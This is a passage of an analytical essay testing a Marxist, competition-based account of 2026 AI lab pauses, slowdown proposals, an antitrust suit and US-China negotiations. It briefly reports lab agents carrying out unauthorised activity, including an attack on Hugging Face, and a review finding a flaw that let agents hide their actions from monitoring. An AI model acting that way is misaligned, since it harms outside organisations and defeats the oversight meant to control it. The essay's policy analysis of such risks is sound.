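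Anthropic's six-week pause is harder to explain away, because no incident forced it. The estimate that a month's delay costs about 12 per cent of revenue implies that six weeks would cost about 16 per cent. But Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion from new shareholders, so it could afford the loss. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of its two strongest models on 9 November. Investors plainly didn't panic, as its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise doesn't prove that they liked the pause, though, because index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes.

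The Mythos delay comes closest to a counterexample. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic did sacrifice some of its competitive position, but it did so while it was ahead, when a firm can most easily wait. By the third quarter OpenAI was growing faster, though it is hard to say how much the delay contributed.

Each of these replies is reasonable alone, but together they can protect the argument from any evidence against it. A defender could say that a long pause was good for business because it reassured investors, that a costly pause was only partial because some research continued, or that any pause that ended was only temporary. To avoid this, a defender has to say in advance which kinds of pause competition should prevent.

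It would be fair to count a pause as evidence against the Marxist explanation if a lab stopped developing more capable models for six months while a close rival continued, did so mainly to protect outsiders, lost customers as a result, and kept the same leaders. Nothing in 2026 met that standard. Defenders of the explanation should either accept this threshold, and with it the possibility of being proved wrong, or propose another.

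A smaller test will come in January. If a rival releases a much stronger model in December, the Marxist explanation gains support if Anthropic starts training with its security work unfinished, and loses some if Anthropic extends the delay. The result will be hard to judge because Anthropic alone decides whether the work is finished.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic will accept a much longer wait if the others have to wait too. This is what one would expect if competition limited how long a lab could wait alone, though Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and might lengthen the wait.

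### Slowing down together

On 4 June Anthropic published a report warning that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal that labs in several countries slow down or pause together if each could verify that the others had done so. Anthropic said a pause by one lab alone would achieve much less.

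Anthropic's call for a pause got a cool response. OpenAI had said two days earlier that elected governments, not a single company, should set the pace. Other critics noticed that Anthropic had filed to sell shares three days before the call. The company released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it.

Three months later the leaders of the biggest labs endorsed a slowdown. Competition between them had not eased, so it can't explain the change. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Coxon had resigned, and more than 1,200 lab employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evidence of danger can apparently change what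 executives say they want, even when their commercial position stays the same.

They propose less than a pause. In September Amodei wrote that "progress will still seem fast" after the slowdown he wanted. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes his three steps: put independent reviewers inside the labs, coordinate safety standards among democratic countries, and eventually seek global agreements. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

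Smaller companies say a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, puts the institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he says that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the labs with the most computing power, money and customers.

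Whether they are right depends on whom the rule covers. If every company stops, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind. If only the leaders slow to half speed and the institute keeps its present pace, it catches up in a year. The rule would then have to cover the institute too, or the least restricted developer would soon take the lead. Audits are a different problem, because a large lab can spread their cost over far more sales than a small one can. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" for this reason, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

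A slowdown could also save the leading labs money. If two labs agreed to develop new models half as often, each would spend about half as much on them and keep its customers. The agreement might make AI safer and still raise the labs' profits, as a cartel raises its members' profits. Marxists of the monopoly-capital school expect giant firms to prefer arrangements like this, so the labs' agreement should surprise them less than it surprises Marxists who stress ruthless competition.

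Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers sued these companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. They argue that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, largely on 12 September, when three of the leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay. They say this reduces the value of paid subscriptions because the products will improve more slowly. They want to represent subscribers across the United States.

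The case is still at an early stage. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the proceedings. That ruling doesn't settle whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

In Marx's example, rivals put pressure on the factory owner simply by selling more cheaply. The suit adds a legal risk that his account of competition leaves out, because American law can punish rivals who agree to relieve that pressure. Amodei anticipated this and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, whereas Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*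 (2026). They therefore accept that a government could impose limits that they say the labs may not agree on privately.

### What Marxists expect of the state

Marxists disagree about why a capitalist state would restrain capital. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, called the modern state "the ideal personification of the total national capital". On this view, the state protects the conditions that all firms need, sometimes against the firms. An employer who exhausts his workers profits for a while, but every employer suffers if the next generation is too sick to work. Marx wrote in chapter 10 of *Capital* that limits on working hours came from the same necessity that made farmers spread fertiliser on exhausted soil.

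In the same chapter Marx calls the normal working day the product of "a protracted civil war, more or less dissembled" between capitalists and workers. The Factory Acts also fit this description, since workers campaigned for them for decades and many owners resisted. The two explanations are compatible up to a point, because a limit may serve employers in the long run and they may still refuse it until somebody makes them accept it.

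They lead to different expectations about AI. If the state looks after capital as a whole, it should act when the labs' rivalry starts to damage other businesses. Such damage has already happened. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Yet Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The White House accord in September left the companies to police themselves.

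Defenders of Engels's view can point to the word "national" and argue that a government may think American capital as a whole gains more from beating China than it loses from a few break-ins. That is plausible, but if the theory can explain both why a government passes a law and why it doesn't, it is little help in predicting which will happen.

The American sociologist Fred Block offered a more specific explanation in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977). He argued that officials need a healthy economy to raise taxes and keep public support, so they avoid policies that would frighten investors, even if no businessman asks them to. Four companies planned to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, mostly in AI, and a pause that made their new data centres look unnecessary could damage the whole American economy. Block's argument explains why officials are reluctant to order a pause without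 assuming that politicians work for the labs. On his account, a government might change its mind if, for instance, an accident frightened investors more than regulation did.

If workers' struggle wins limits, lab employees may be the workers who matter most. Ya Libnan reports that many at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. If enough researchers refused to work, they could pause a lab without its board's consent. But the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in November 2023 had leverage because Microsoft wanted to hire them. Such an offer would undermine a pause, since a rival that hired the researchers could continue the race. Unlike Lancashire mill hands, many lab employees also own shares whose value depends on the company's growth.

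Amodei's proposals for a law would still give outsiders considerable power through mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, reviewers with the access of an employee, and a government able to block training or releases. Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with labs proving that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. The main difference is that Amodei's waiting period limits speed, while OpenAI's thresholds limit capability. A threshold would be difficult to enforce unless regulators could measure a model's intelligence, whereas anyone with access to a lab's records could check whether it had waited 90 days.

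OpenAI's lobbying will show whether it means what it says. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Since those audits would bind its competitors too, competition is a poor excuse for opposing them. OpenAI might reasonably prefer one federal law to differing state laws, but then it should support strict federal audits.

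### "The Chinese won't pause"

The American government answers the labs mainly by pointing to competition with China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Trump wrote that only China was happy about the fears of rogue AI.

Bessent's reasoning depends on what China would do if the United States paused, and he offered no evidence about that. If China would carry on regardless, the United States would lose its lead by pausing. If China would also pause, a US refusal to pause keeps both countries in a race that neither may want. China has not paused so far, but that doesn't settle the question, because the United States hasn't paused either.

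Public statements from Beijing favour cooperation. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. These statements don't show that China would pause. Xi did not offer to slow Chinese labs, and a country that is behind, if free to catch up, gains more from a freeze than the leader does. But they do make it harder to assume that China would refuse.

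In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents and to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes Bessent's plans to exchange methods for testing models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

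None of these measures requires either country to train a model more slowly. They resemble the White House accord, in which the labs accepted inspection but did not agree to any delay. Still, exchanging warnings and testing methods may help the governments learn how to verify a stricter agreement. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

American restrictions on chips work in the opposite direction. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened them days before the Shenzhen meeting and that China threatened countermeasures. Amodei also wants strict limits on chip exports. Such limits could lengthen the American lead and give American labs more time to be careful. But they could also persuade China that the United States wants to win and that a slowdown is one way it hopes to do so.

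Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks even a longer lead would not be enough. A country with a one-year lead can spend at most a year on safety before its rival catches up, and he thinks the work may take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he therefore argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China appeared determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

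His plan is a better answer to Bessent than a promise to pause for ever, because it says what to do if China refuses. The risk depends on how quickly American officials could recognise a refusal, since China could negotiate for a year while its labs caught up. Amodei accepts this danger and says that a global agreement needs "ironclad verifiability", or must be limited enough that cheating would not be "militarily existential".

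### Marxists against the pause

Not every Marxist welcomes companies' admissions that competition is dangerous. In *Behind the "A.I. Catastrophe" stampede* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), Andre Damon accepts that powerful AI is dangerous in the hands of profit-seeking companies. But he thinks politicians, the media and the labs have turned a genuine warning into a panic, which they are using to tie AI to American foreign policy and keep it beyond democratic control. He compares this to the Bush administration's warnings about a "mushroom cloud" before it invaded Iraq.

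Damon predicted that reviewers chosen by the labs would amount to self-policing designed to prevent binding regulation. The White House accord, signed two weeks later, supports him on self-policing. But the comparison with Iraq is weak, because the Bush administration spread the alarm itself, whereas Trump dismissed the alarm about AI. Amodei also asked for binding regulation in November, including a power to block releases. Damon could reply that the labs expect to write the rules, but he would need evidence of this from the drafting or lobbying.

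He also treats the range of people who joined the alarm, from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, as a sign of a campaign. A more ordinary explanation is that people with different aims often support the same limit, as factory workers and Tory landowners did in the 1840s.

In *Is AI going to kill us all?*, Sebastian Wittekindt (2026) of the Revolutionary Communist International argues that, with today's technology, AI cannot improve itself in an accelerating loop, the danger that worries Coxon most. He says recent progress has come from training ever larger models on more data, and that shortages and bottlenecks limit how fast this can go. He adds that the models draw their abilities from humanity's accumulated knowledge, which a few companies have taken without paying. He therefore considers the "intelligence explosion" a misunderstanding of what AI is.

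This claim is more technical than Marxist. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks that physical limits and the weaknesses of current models are obstacles to runaway self-improvement. But Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. That shows AI speeding up part of the work, but it doesn't show that AI can improve itself without people, so Wittekindt's bottlenecks could still hold. Even if he is right, there is a case for pausing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any intelligence explosion, and a lab that can't contain its current models has a good reason to delay the next one.

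Readers persuaded by Damon should want a slowdown that the public controls, while those persuaded by Wittekindt can reasonably ignore extinction and concentrate on who owns the models and who loses work to them. Both positions are consistent with believing that competition drives the labs, so a Marxist needs more than that belief to decide whether to support a pause.

John Ganz wants society to coordinate investment, which suggests another way to slow AI development. Labs need money, chips and electricity to train larger models, so a public body that allocated investment could slow them by approving fewer data centres, without having to judge whether each model was safe. It would also remove much of the threat from rivals, because a competitor could not simply raise more money. Ganz's own proposal does not go this far. The main weakness of this approach is that officials who wanted growth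 or military power could just as easily speed the labs up.

### Inspectors, owners and planners

People who think verified agreements can work within capitalism ask a less ambitious question, which is whether somebody can make cheating unprofitable. The Factory Acts and the agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer both worked while companies stayed in private hands. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, suggests judging AI by the standard we apply to airlines, which succeed by being punctual and not crashing.

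If a lab could earn an extra $6 billion by secretly training through a 90-day pause, and inspectors caught one cheat in three, a fine would have to exceed $18 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If inspectors caught nine in ten, a $7 billion fine would be enough. A regulator could also ban the sale of any model trained during the pause, which would remove most of the gain. This is why Amodei's proposal to let governments block releases matters more than the audits alone.

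Fudan University's analysts doubt that inspectors could catch many cheats. Labs can train models inside private data centres, outsiders can't see improvements in algorithms, and AI may pass through several generations while governments negotiate. The analysts are right that AI development is harder to inspect than missile silos. They also argue that an agreement could not cover the thousands of startups and university groups working on AI. A pause on frontier models wouldn't need to cover them, at least at first, because very few organisations can afford the computing power. Governments could begin with the largest data centres and the handful of companies that supply their chips.

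Even inspectors inside a lab may miss things. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not confirmed this. If a company can lose track of its own agents, a foreign inspector will struggle to tell whether it is keeping a promise. But the reviewers found the flaw because OpenAI let them in, so even incomplete access is useful.

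Marxists can fairly say that owners will keep trying to weaken any agreement that reduces their profits. That is a reason to pay inspectors well and protect them from the industry, and perhaps to want public ownership too, but not to refuse the agreement. Marx called the ten-hour law "the victory of a principle", although the mills remained privately owned.

Planned economies might still race. A government that owned every lab in its country could order them all to pause, which no American executive can do. It could also order them to hurry, as the Soviet government did with its weapons programmes. If China and the United States both planned their economies, each might still fear what the other would do with superintelligence, and planning alone would not let either inspect the other's data centres.

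Damon and Wittekindt both write for organisations in the Trotskyist tradition, which holds that socialism cannot last in one country. On that view, planning would end the race only if it were international. A single international plan would leave no rivals to race against, though the planners could still be reckless for other reasons. But the United States and China would have to agree on far more than an inspection treaty requires, and Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether the two countries can reach even such a treaty before AI starts building its successors.
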